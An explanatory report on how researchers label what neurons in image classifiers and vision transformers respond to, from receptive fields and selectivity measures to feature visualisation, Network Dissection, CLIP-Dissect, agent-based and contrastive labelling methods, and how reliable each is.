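# What neurons at different depths of an image classifier respond to, and how far their labels can be trusted

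## What is a neuron in an image classifier, and what would it mean for one to encode a texture or a part?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "school bus". Most classifiers since 2012 have been deep neural networks, in which the picture passes through a stack of layers and each layer does simple arithmetic on the output of the one before it. The arithmetic depends on millions of numbers called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the scores match the labels people gave to a large collection of example pictures. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should compute, but researchers who examine them after training find many individual units, called neurons, that respond to things with ordinary names, such as stripes, fur, wheels and dogs' heads.

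### From pixels to a class

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet, which is simple enough to follow step by step. It is a convolutional network, which means it works mostly by sliding small filters across the image.

The input is a colour image 227 pixels on a side, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a block of weights 11 pixels wide and 11 high. The network lays the filter over a patch of that size, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds up the products. The sum is large when the patch resembles the arrangement of light, dark and colour in the weights. Negative sums are set to zero. The network repeats this calculation every four pixels across and down the image, at 55 × 55 positions in all. The resulting grid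 of numbers, called the filter's activation map, shows where the image matches the filter and how closely.

The first layer has 96 filters and so produces 96 maps, or channels. A filter in the second layer works the same way but slides over the first layer's maps instead of over pixels, so it can combine, for example, an edge at one place with another edge beside it. A pooling step between some of the layers shrinks the maps. AlexNet's version replaces each 3 × 3 window of a map with its largest number and moves the window two positions at a time, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. After five convolutional layers, two "fully connected" layers, each with 4,096 outputs, combine the values from every position, and a final layer turns the result into 1,000 class scores.

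In this report, a neuron is one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one filter and the map it produces. Krizhevsky and colleagues counted differently. They gave AlexNet 500,000 neurons, which makes sense only if every cell of every map is a separate neuron. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 1,376 channels. Counting by channel suits the question of what neurons detect, because all the cells in a map apply the same filter, only at different positions.

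A neuron's activation can therefore be a whole map or a single number. Researchers often reduce the map to a number by averaging it, and *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a recent method for labelling neurons automatically, still does this. Averaging discards location, so a strong response to one small wheel can produce the same number as a faint response across the whole picture.

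### How much of the image a neuron covers

The value of a first-layer neuron at one position depends only on an 11 × 11 region of pixels, called its receptive field. Receptive fields grow with depth by an amount that depends only on the architecture. Each layer widens the receptive field by one less than its filter width, multiplied by the distance in input pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer below.

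In AlexNet, neighbouring positions after the first layer are 4 pixels apart. Pooling over three positions widens the receptive field from 11 to 19 pixels and doubles the spacing to 8. The second layer's filters are five positions wide, so their field is 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. Another pooling step widens the field to 67 pixels and doubles the spacing to 16, so each later layer of three-wide filters adds 32 pixels. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) lists the resulting sizes. The channel counts and map sizes below come from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014).

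| Layer | Neurons | Activation map | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55 × 55 | 11 |
| conv2 | 256 | 27 × 27 | 51 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 163 |

An early neuron cannot detect anything larger than its field. A car wheel that takes up 100 pixels of a photograph is simply out of reach for conv1, where at most a short piece of the rim fits in the window. Colours and edges do fit. (A wheel far off in the background might fit too, but at 11 pixels across there is little left of it to tell it from any other dark ring.)

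The field sizes in the table are upper limits. A conv5 neuron can take in most of a face, but it may respond only to a patch of skin. To measure how much of the field mattered in practice, Zhou and colleagues took the images that most strongly activated each neuron, covered a small square at about 5,000 different places, and recorded how far the activation changed. After the last pooling step, the theoretical field is 195 pixels across, but the region that made a difference averaged about 72 pixels across, roughly a seventh of the area. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reached a similar result by mathematical analysis, showing that influence is strongest at the centre of the field and falls off towards the edges approximately as a bell curve.

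### Vision transformers, and the other networks

Vision transformers have no such limit. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which treats the image as a sequence of patches and does not use a convolutional network. In ViT-B/16, a common version, the network represents each 16-by-16-pixel patch as a list of 768 numbers. Twelve blocks then process these lists. Each block has an attention step, which lets each patch draw information from all the others, and a feed-forward step, which works on each patch separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072 and compressing them back to 768.

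In a vision transformer, a neuron is one output of a feed-forward layer. It has a value at every patch, and these values form a map. Each block has two feed-forward layers, and researchers differ over which to use. The first expands each patch to 3,072 values, and the second compresses these to 768. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, chose the expanded values after finding that images synthesised to activate the attention step's components were mostly unreadable. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same layer in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled the compressed values instead. Over twelve blocks, the expanded layers have 36,864 neurons and the compressed layers have 9,216. Ghiasi and colleagues suspected that compression mixes unrelated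 things, and if they are right, the choice of layer affects how easy the neurons are to label.

Because attention reaches the whole image, even a first-block neuron has a receptive field that covers all of it and could in principle respond to a whole animal. But activations tend to stay local. Ghiasi and colleagues show a fifth-block neuron that responds to the pebbles in a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road and hardly at all to the lizard.

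Three more convolutional networks appear often in this literature. VGG-16, which Oxford's Visual Geometry Group released in 2014, has thirteen convolutional layers of 3 × 3 filters followed by three fully connected layers. Its receptive fields grow from 3 pixels in the first convolutional layer to 196 in the last, according to *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014). InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a Google network from the same year that applies filters of several sizes in parallel within a layer and joins their maps. Researchers who study individual neurons by hand came to favour it. ResNet-50, from Microsoft in 2015, has fifty layers and adds the input of each block of layers to its output, which lets information from early layers pass forward unchanged. Its last convolutional stage has 2,048 channels. Zaigrajew and colleagues still used ResNet-50 in 2026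 to test their labelling method, along with ViT-B/16 and a newer transformer, DINOv3.

What a neuron responds to also depends on the network's training data. The standard ImageNet training set has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly objects, including many kinds of dog. Places is a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and airfields; one version has 2.4 million images in 205 classes and another has 1.6 million in 365. *Places* (2016) compared two copies of AlexNet, one trained on each dataset. Among late neurons, the ImageNet copy had more detectors of dogs' and people's heads, while the Places copy had more detectors of beds, chairs and buildings.

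### Colours, textures, patterns, parts and objects

Shuffling the pieces of an image helps distinguish the categories. If you cut a photograph of gravel into small squares and rearrange them, the result still looks like gravel, because gravel is a texture, a surface appearance that depends on local statistics. If you do the same to a wheel, it no longer looks like a wheel, because a wheel is an object part, a component with its own shape and its own place in something larger. The car it belongs to is an object. Stripes are a pattern, a regular repeated arrangement, and fall in between, since each square stays striped but the lines no longer join up. Rearranging the squares does not affect a colour such as blue.

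A neuron that encodes a texture, such as gravel, should respond to gravel on a road and in a riverbed, but not to other surfaces. A neuron that encodes a part, such as a wheel, should respond to wheels of many materials, but not to rubber and spokes that aren't arranged as a wheel.

Published counts do not always use these distinctions. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared neurons with 1,197 annotated concepts, sorted into colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Their 47 "textures" include *chequered*, which is a pattern in the sense above. The human labellers in the 2014 study of scene networks had a single group for textures and patterns, with wood and square grids as examples. That study also raised a deeper problem with "part". Mouth, nose and eyes are the parts of a face that have names and functions,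 but a network may not divide a face the same way, and a different division might work equally well. A neuron that responds to, say, one eye and the bridge of the nose would still be a part detector, although the part it detects has no name.

Even with clear categories, a single picture reveals little about which one a neuron encodes. For example, a stripe neuron, a leg neuron and a zebra neuron could all respond strongly at the same spot on a zebra's foreleg. Their maps at that spot would look alike, and all three labels would correctly describe what is there. (In Zhou, Bau and colleagues' data, one pixel can likewise be labeled cat, leg and black at once.) More pictures are needed to distinguish the three neurons. A striped awning activates only the stripe neuron, a brown horse's leg activates only the leg neuron, and a zebra standing in tall grass with its legs hidden activates the stripe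 and zebra neurons but not the leg neuron. Photographs of animals include many zebras but few awnings, so a researcher who collects the strongest responses from such a dataset may never see the picture needed to tell the neurons apart.

### Which neurons count as high-scoring

No one inspects every neuron closely. Studies usually pick the ones that score high on some measure, and at least three measures are in use.

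One way to judge what a neuron encodes is to measure how closely its activity matches a concept. Network Dissection, the method of Zhou, Bau and colleagues, compares the regions where a neuron is active with the regions that annotators marked as, for instance, "wheel". It divides the area the two share by the total area they cover, a ratio called the intersection over union.

Another is selectivity for a class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, defined it as

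selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest its average over all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on zebras and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The scale runs from 0, for no preference, to 1, for a neuron active on a single class. The two measures can disagree badly. A perfect wheel detector has a high overlap with wheels, but it responds to cars, buses, bicycles and tractors and so has only modest selectivity for any of them.

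The remaining measure is a neuron's importance to the output, which is tested by setting its activation to zero and measuring how much worse the network performs. Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective neurons mattered no more than unselective ones, including in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, the selective neurons mattered less (a correlation of −0.43). They concluded that focusing on selective neurons might be misleading.

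Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that a neuron's importance depends on whether one measures accuracy over all classes or on a single class. Removing one bed-detecting neuron from an AlexNet trained on Places lowered accuracy over all 365 scene classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. A neuron's selectivity was a good guide to the worst loss on any one class but a poor guide to the overall loss. This finding and the earlier one both seem to hold, for different senses of "important".

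The two studies are compatible, and later work added detail to both. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed neurons from a VGG-16 trained on Places and found that those that mattered to many classes matched concepts better than those that mattered to only one class or none. A list of the best concept detectors will therefore differ from a list of the best single-class specialists.

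*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removal tests show what a finished network relies on, but not whether it had to learn selective neurons. In transformers, the choice of measure can even change which layers a study describes. Wang and colleagues scored neurons by their influence on the output in two networks with nearly identical structures, one trained from the start on labelled images and the other trained first to fill in hidden patches. The distribution of influential neurons across the layers was almost reversed between the two.

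### Three senses of a reliable label

Suppose a neuron has the label "animal". Calling the label reliable could mean that different annotators who saw the same images would choose or accept that word.

Encoding a texture or a part could also mean that the label predicts the neuron's response. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) argues that a label should predict which inputs activate a neuron strongly and which do not. In its small example, a neuron responds to pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not to pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Anyone who looks at only the first three will accept the label "animal", which fits all of them, but that label wrongly predicts a response to the other three. The label "pet" predicts all six responses correctly.

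It could also mean that the network uses the neuron in the way the label suggests. A neuron might respond to every pet and to nothing else, yet the later layers might make almost no use of it. The label "pet" would then describe the neuron's response correctly but explain almost none of the network's decisions. The bed neuron meets this standard better, because removing it most harmed the classification of scenes where one would expect a bed.

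## How is a neuron found to be selective for a texture, a pattern or a part?

To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher runs pictures through the network and compares the neuron's activations. The pictures may come from a photo collection, an optimiser, a drawing program or an image generator, and a person or another program then describes the result. What a method can establish depends largely on the choice of pictures, because only some pictures activate a stripe neuron and a zebra neuron differently.

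### Looking at the strongest responses

The simplest method is to run every image in a dataset through the network and look at the ten or twenty that activate the neuron most. The researcher can then enlarge the neuron's activation map to the size of each image and black out the pixels where the activation is below a threshold, leaving only the patches that activated the neuron. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) used 15 masked images per neuron, with the threshold at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations.

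A mask can show that a neuron responded to the dog and not to the lawn, but it is much less useful for telling whether the neuron responded to the dog's fur or its muzzle, because both occupy the same patch. The masks are also coarse. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, neighbouring cells of the activation map are 16 pixels apart, too far to trace the outline of an eye.

Sorting images by activation also brings up whatever tends to accompany the feature in the dataset. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) describes neuron 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1, and the images that activate it most strongly include many photographs of clocks. Other tests in the paper showed that the neuron responds to curves, including the round rim of a clock, but someone who saw only those images might well call it a clock neuron.

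The top images are also an extreme sample. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for some of the easiest neurons to label in two ResNets. The labels fitted the top 0.1% well, but by the top 1% many of the images were only loosely related to them, although the labels of colour neurons still fitted better. Part of the reason may be that the dataset has too few images of some things, such as bathrooms, to fill the larger samples.

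### Synthesising an image

Feature visualisation dispenses with the dataset and builds an image to order. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise. They compute, for every pixel, how much a small change in its value would raise the neuron's activation. These slopes together make up the gradient. They then move all the pixels a little way uphill and repeat:

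x_next = x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation and ε is a small step size. Training a network uses the same calculus, but it adjusts the weights and keeps the images fixed. a(x) can be the value at one position or the whole map, and Olah and colleagues mostly used the whole map.

Without further constraints, the procedure produces an image that activates the neuron strongly but is full of fine, meaningless patterns and does not resemble a photograph. Nobody fully understands why, but part of the cause seems to be that pooling layers, and filters that move several pixels at a time, leave a chequerboard pattern in the gradient. The remedy is regularisation, which adds constraints that favour more natural images.

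Olah and colleagues sort the constraints into three families. The first penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step. This removes noise but also discourages real edges and, presumably, fine textures such as fur. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still work after a small movement can build up. The third restricts the search to images that a separately trained generator can produce. Those results look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell what came from the neuron and what from the generator. The strongest constraint would be to allow only real photographs, which would mean going back to searching for the photographs that most activate the neuron.

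An advantage of optimising an image over searching a dataset is that the image need not include a whole clock face if a rim is enough to activate the neuron. For neuron 379, optimisation produced curves every time, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewarded varied images.

That extra term helps to tell textures from parts. Olah and colleagues show a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 whose synthesised image has two eyes under downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. When they synthesised several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all showed fur. Dataset images that activated the neuron also fitted this pattern, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. The neuron mostly encoded a texture, although the single synthesised image had suggested a part. However, the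 extra term can itself add irrelevant details, such as eyes, because it pushes the images to differ.

### Whether synthesised images can be trusted

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first tried to make feature visualisation fail. They built a replacement for the unit that responds to feathers in InceptionV1's last layer. The replacement still responds to feathers in photographs, but visualising it produces a picture of a doughnut.

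The trick relies on a small added classifier that distinguishes photographs from the optimiser's images. This is easy because the optimiser starts from noise, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. The new unit passes on the value of the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the value of the doughnut unit when it is synthetic, so the optimiser moves towards an image of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues scrambled the visualisations of the whole last layer this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the design, they could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa.

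A second trick, which needs no classifier, relies on synthesised images usually activating neurons far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added filters to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the natural range. All 512 neurons in one layer then produced nearly the same synthesised image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Researchers studying fur detectors rarely have to worry about sabotage, though an outside auditor might, so a test on an ordinary InceptionV1 is more relevant to them. If a synthesised "cat" explains how the network handles cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different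 classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means that the activations for a synthesised cat were about as similar to those for a photographed cat as the activations for a photographed pizza were. The score rose only in the last third.

This result is evidence against treating a visualisation as a sample of what the network normally processes. It is less clear how far the result applies to a fur neuron in a middle layer. The test used visualisations of last-layer units, because those are the only units for which everyone knows what the right answer is, and a middle-layer neuron has fewer layers below it in which the network could process visualisations and natural images differently.

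Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better regularisation alone cannot remove these limits. For an unknown neural network, knowing the images that maximise and minimise a unit's activation, and the activation for each, does not guarantee better predictions for other images than always guessing the midpoint of those two activations.

A simple unit might multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. The image that maximises its activation is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. This image shows the sign of every weight, and the unit's highest and lowest activations show the total size of the weights, but they don't show how that total is divided among the pixels. The visualisation therefore doesn't determine how the unit responds to other images, unless the images have only one pixel.

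The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible image, so visualisations of real neurons could still predict responses to photographs fairly well. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside dataset images. They add that an adversary can manipulate dataset images too.

### Drawing the stimulus

A researcher can test a hypothesis about a neuron by drawing pictures that vary in one respect at a time and recording its responses. Neuroscientists have long studied biological neurons this way. Cammarata and colleagues borrowed the approach to test the hypothesis that each of InceptionV1's curve detectors responds to curves of a particular orientation.

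Researchers wrote a program that draws a curve with any chosen orientation and radius. The best of these plain drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. As the curve rotated away from the orientation that most activated one neuron, that neuron's response fell and another's rose. Together, the neurons covered most orientations. Changing the radius affected their responses much less, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

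The next test used angles, two straight lines that meet at a point, to check whether the neurons responded to anything with the right general direction. An angle activated them when one of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, but more weakly than a curve did. The response grew as the program rounded off the corner.

These drawings can rule out explanations that browsing images cannot. The neuron responds to an arc on a blank background, so it cannot depend on clocks. The test also showed that barely visible changes to a curve sometimes shifted a response by several standard deviations, so the detectors are more fragile than their visualisations suggest.

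A neuron might still respond to something else in real photographs. To check this, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated neuron 379. Activation clearly differed between the groups. But strong activations are very rare, and he and his colleagues found that curves and imperfect curves together accounted for only 55% of the neuron's total activation.

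They attribute the rest mainly to labelling mistakes and noisy images. Tracing which inputs had activated the neuron gives this some support, because it revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But the same explanation could be used to defend almost any label, and the drawn curves are stronger evidence than the sorting.

The method works well here because orientation and radius are enough to specify a curve, and a short program can draw it. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used the same drawings to check that hand-built curve neurons behaved like the learned ones. No such program covers all fur, and nobody has described a dog's muzzle with just those two numbers. The method also needs a starting hypothesis about each neuron, so it suits a few well-studied neurons better than the thousands in a whole network.

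### Network Dissection

Network Dissection can label every neuron in a network, but it can't draw arbitrary images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) published the method in *Network Dissection*, and Zhou and colleagues describe it at greater length. It uses a network and Broden, a dataset that combines several collections of annotated images.

Broden has about 63,000 images and 1,197 concepts, including 47 textures and 234 parts. Annotators outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images, and a program assigned each pixel one of eleven colours. The dataset merges synonyms and drops words for position, so a left front leg counts as "leg". On average, a part concept has 854 images and a texture concept has 140.

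For each neuron, the procedure is as follows.

1. Record the activation map for every image in Broden.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at just 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the neuron's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the annotated region of every concept, and keep the concept that matches best.

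The measure of the match is the intersection over union, which adds up pixels over many images at once:

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in either one)

The neuron counts as a detector of the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU is above 0.04. Zhou and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

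A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. A neuron whose mask covers 10,000 pixels passes if it shares 700 of them with a concept that covers 8,000, because the union is 10,000 + 8,000 − 700 = 17,300 pixels and 700 / 17,300 ≈ 0.0405. In this example, 93% of the neuron's mask lies outside the concept, and the mask misses more than 90% of the concept.

The overlap is still much larger than chance would produce. A mask of 10,000 pixels covers 0.5% of an area of 2 million pixels, so if it were placed there at random, it would share about 40 pixels with the concept. The real overlap is more than 17 times that. The cut-off therefore establishes that the neuron and the concept are related, but not that "detector" is the right word for the relationship.

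Common concepts also face a limit on their score that small, rare parts do not, because every mask covers about 0.5% of the dataset, however common the concept is. If grey pixels made up more than 12.5% of Broden, even a neuron that responded only to grey could not score above 0.04, since 0.5% divided by 12.5% is 0.04.

The IoU for a concept is calculated only on images with at least one label of the same kind, so the score for "striped" comes from the texture images and the score for "leg" from the photographs with outlined parts. A zebra in one of those photographs doesn't affect the score for "striped". The texture label also covers the whole image, so a neuron that responds only along the edges of the stripes scores lower because it misses the gaps between them. The method labels the neuron with whichever concept scores higher, even though the two scores are based on different images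 and different kinds of labels.

### Labels beyond a fixed list

A neuron that responds to something missing from Broden gets a poor score, however clear its behaviour is. Later methods loosened the vocabulary.

MILAN, the method of Hernandez and colleagues, writes a phrase. They showed people the 15 masked images of each of some 20,000 neurons from seven networks and asked what the highlighted regions had in common, collecting three answers per neuron. They then trained a captioning model on these answers. For a new neuron with image set E, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest score:

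score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe these images with the phrase d. The second lowers the score if people use d for many different kinds of neurons. With λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely d becomes once the images in the set are known.

Suppose the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 0.2 for these images and 0.1 in general, and gives "spotted fur" 0.05 for these images and 0.001 in general. "Animals" has become twice as likely and "spotted fur" fifty times as likely, so with λ = 1 "spotted fur" scores much higher. But full subtraction also lowers the scores of ordinary words like "the" and produces clumsy phrases, so Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2. With that value, "animals" scores higher in this example, at −1.15 compared with −1.61 for "spotted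 fur". This may be one reason why Oikarinen and Weng often found MILAN's labels too generic.

MILAN can describe relations that no list of nouns would include, such as the top edges of horizontal objects. It also makes mistakes that a fixed list would prevent. It labeled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it sometimes described the background instead of the highlighted regions.

CLIP-Dissect needs no human descriptions of neurons. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. One turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a piece of text, in such a way that a picture and its caption end up close together. Oikarinen and Weng use CLIP to compare every image in a dataset with each of the 20,000 most common English words. The result is a large table, the concept-activation matrix, which shows how well each word fits each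 image. They also record the neuron's average activation on each image, and then look for the word t whose column in the table best matches the neuron:

score(t) = Σ log(1 + m(x) · (p(t | x) − 1)) − λ · log p(t)

The sum runs over the images x. The probability p(t | x) comes from the table, and m(x) is the assumed chance that image x belongs among the neuron's examples. m(x) falls from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero after that. A word that does not fit the strongest image at all loses about 6.2 points, and one that does not fit the hundredth loses about 3.5, so no single odd image can rule out a good word. The last term, with λ = 1, lowers the score of words that fit the top images of the layer's neurons in general.

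CLIP-Dissect is fast, labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, but it averages away the location of each response and compares words with whole images. Oikarinen and Weng report that it labelled a first-layer neuron "zebra" when the neuron was probably detecting stripes, and another "underwater" when it was probably detecting blue. Human annotators also made the second mistake. The method missed a neuron for white backgrounds as well. The zebra error occurred even though the word list contains "stripes", because the photographs with stripes were of zebras and the method doesn't examine parts of a photograph separately.

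*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, which recovers some information about location by adding crops around the most active regions to the image set. A captioning model describes each of the top images, and GPT-3.5 condenses the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then makes ten new pictures for each candidate, and the neuron's responses to them help choose the final label. If the candidates are "spider" and "spider's web", a picture of a web with no spider in it can separate them. The test is limited by the generator, because a picture generated for "wheel" may well include most of a car.

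In MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model that can also interpret images chooses the experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes the instructions for a compact version. The model writes short programs that can fetch a neuron's top-activating images, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response to any of them. Under these instructions, it must try one to three prompts or edits at a time and revise its hypotheses after each result. After 25 rounds, it must give a final description and a short label.

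*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends the same design with newer models, more flexible code, and tools that summarise a set of images or describe only the regions that activated the neuron. Of the automatic methods, these agents come closest to what Cammarata and colleagues did by hand. For instance, an agent could edit a photograph of a zebra to make the animal plain brown, then measure how strongly the neuron still responds. Such a test relies on the language model to propose the edit and on the image editor to change only the stripes.

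In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) raise a different objection, that all these labels describe only the top of a neuron's range. They switched off each neuron in a ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much the network's output changed on 50,000 images. The 15 images that activated a neuron most, which are the only ones MILAN uses, accounted for an average of 0.258% of its total effect. That is nearly nine times their share of the images, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the effect.

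A linear explanation therefore predicts the neuron's activation on every image as a weighted sum:

s(x) = w₁ · P(c₁ | x) + w₂ · P(c₂ | x) + …

Each P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present in image x, taken either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The method first fits a weighted sum over the whole vocabulary, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then selects from the strongest candidates, adding one concept at a time until another would help little or the list reaches ten. For one neuron in ResNet-50's last stage, the resulting sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The same neuron responds more weakly to dogs and similar animals, which anyone who looked only at its top images would miss.

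### Showing the labeller what does not activate the neuron

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect judge a label by the images that activate the neuron most, and Describe-and-Dissect takes its candidate labels from such images. If a neuron responds to webs and every top image also contains a spider, those images give no evidence against the label "spider". In *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (April 2026), Bouanani, Berend and colleagues add images that look similar but activate the neuron weakly. For each top image, they use CLIP to find the most similar image in the dataset among those that activate the neuron less than average.

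They use these contrasting images twice. First, they show a vision-language model both sets and ask what is present in the activating images but absent from the contrasting ones. On average, 529 of the 600 labels for 200 units were distinct, compared with 390 when the model was given only the activating images. With the largest model they tried, the labels also tracked the activations better, by over 18%.

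Second, they change how the program scores the candidates. CLIP represents each image as a list of numbers, φ, and the method removes from the activating image whatever it shares with its contrasting partner:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ · ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ · φ(x⁻)

Here x⁺ is the activating image, x⁻ is the contrasting one, and the angle brackets measure how similar the two are. The strength γ runs from 0, for no subtraction, to 1. The program averages the results over 30 pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the word closest to the average.

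To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues generated pictures from each one and compared the neuron's response to them with its strongest response in the dataset. On ResNet-50, pictures generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels reached 31.1% of that maximum, and those from the contrastive labels reached 34.4%. When CLIP-Dissect could also choose from labels that a vision-language model had proposed after seeing only activating images, its score rose to 36.4%. Using proposals based on both sets of images raised the score to 38.9%, and adding contrastive scoring raised it to 41.2%. Much of the total gain on this network came from better candidate labels, and contrast added a smaller amount at each stage.

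The gains are statistically reliable when pooled over four networks, but they concern only the 200 most active units in each. In two of the four sets, the units were features rather than neurons. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of learned features. The best example is one of them, which other methods labelled "spider" or "garden spider" and the contrastive method labelled "spider web". The image that activated it fifth most strongly showed a web without a spider. On a different test, which measures how well a label tracks the response to ordinary photographs, Linear Explanations did better, with a correlation of 27.6% against 24.2%.

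Subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responded to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals from the same habitat. Removing what they shared also removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, and the method labeled the feature "elephant tree", a plant. With γ halved, the label referred to the animal again. In a test on skin lesion images, where the two sets had almost identical CLIP embeddings, the full-strength version did worse than CLIP-Dissect, and the half-strength version did best once it had contrastive labels to choose from.

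### Words for textures and words for parts

A method can only report a texture or a part if its vocabulary has a way to express it.

| Method | Where the words come from | Textures and patterns | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 1,197 annotated concepts | 47, labelled on whole images | 234, outlined in photographs |
| MILAN | phrases learned from human descriptions | any phrase, based on masked regions | any phrase, including position |
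| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | single words, no location | single words, no location |
| Describe-and-Dissect | captions condensed by a language model | any phrase the captions suggest | any phrase the captions suggest |
| MAIA | the agent's own description | any phrase, tested on new images | any phrase, tested on new images |
| Linear Explanations | labelled concepts or a word list | weighted sum of up to ten concepts | weighted sum of up to ten concepts |

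The choice of concept list hardly matters for a neuron that responds to a plain pattern. In Oikarinen and Weng's examples, CLIP-Dissect labels one neuron in an early layer of ResNet-50 "stripes", Network Dissection labels it "lined" and MILAN labels it "horizontal stripes". In later layers, the labels start to differ more depending on the list. Zhou and colleagues found a neuron in a scene-trained AlexNet that people called a detector of windows, while Network Dissection labelled it "chequered". Many windows are chequered, so either label could be right, but the first classes it as an object neuron and the second as a texture neuron.

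Open word lists are worst at identifying parts, because captions and common nouns usually name whole things. "Dog" comes up more readily than "muzzle". Dorszewski and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to label vision transformers and sorted the resulting 1,450 different words into categories, with 74 words for textures and materials and 449 for objects and machines. They had no category for parts, so a neuron labelled "wheel" could only count as an object neuron.

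## How are texture neurons and part neurons built up from layer to layer?

A label describes how a neuron responds to images. The weights leading into the neuron show how earlier layers produce that response, because each weight gives the effect of one earlier neuron at one position in the filter's window. Much of the most detailed work on these weights has been on InceptionV1. Its first five layers are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b (3a and 3b for short), and together they have 1,056 neurons.

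In 2020, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI examined all 1,056 neurons, using synthesised images, photographs and the weights into and out of each neuron. The team sorted them into families, whose members often respond to the same thing at different angles or in different colours.

### Edges, lines and the first textures

Most neurons in conv2d0, which works directly on the pixels, are Gabor filters or colour-contrast neurons. A Gabor filter's weights form a few parallel light and dark bands, and it responds to an edge at one angle. A colour-contrast neuron responds to one colour on one side of its window and roughly the opposite colour on the other, such as blue beside yellow. The same two types dominate the first layer of every vision model the team had looked at, although InceptionV1's versions are untidy. The team suspected this was because the training signal reached the early layers poorly,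 since the network predates techniques that now help with this.

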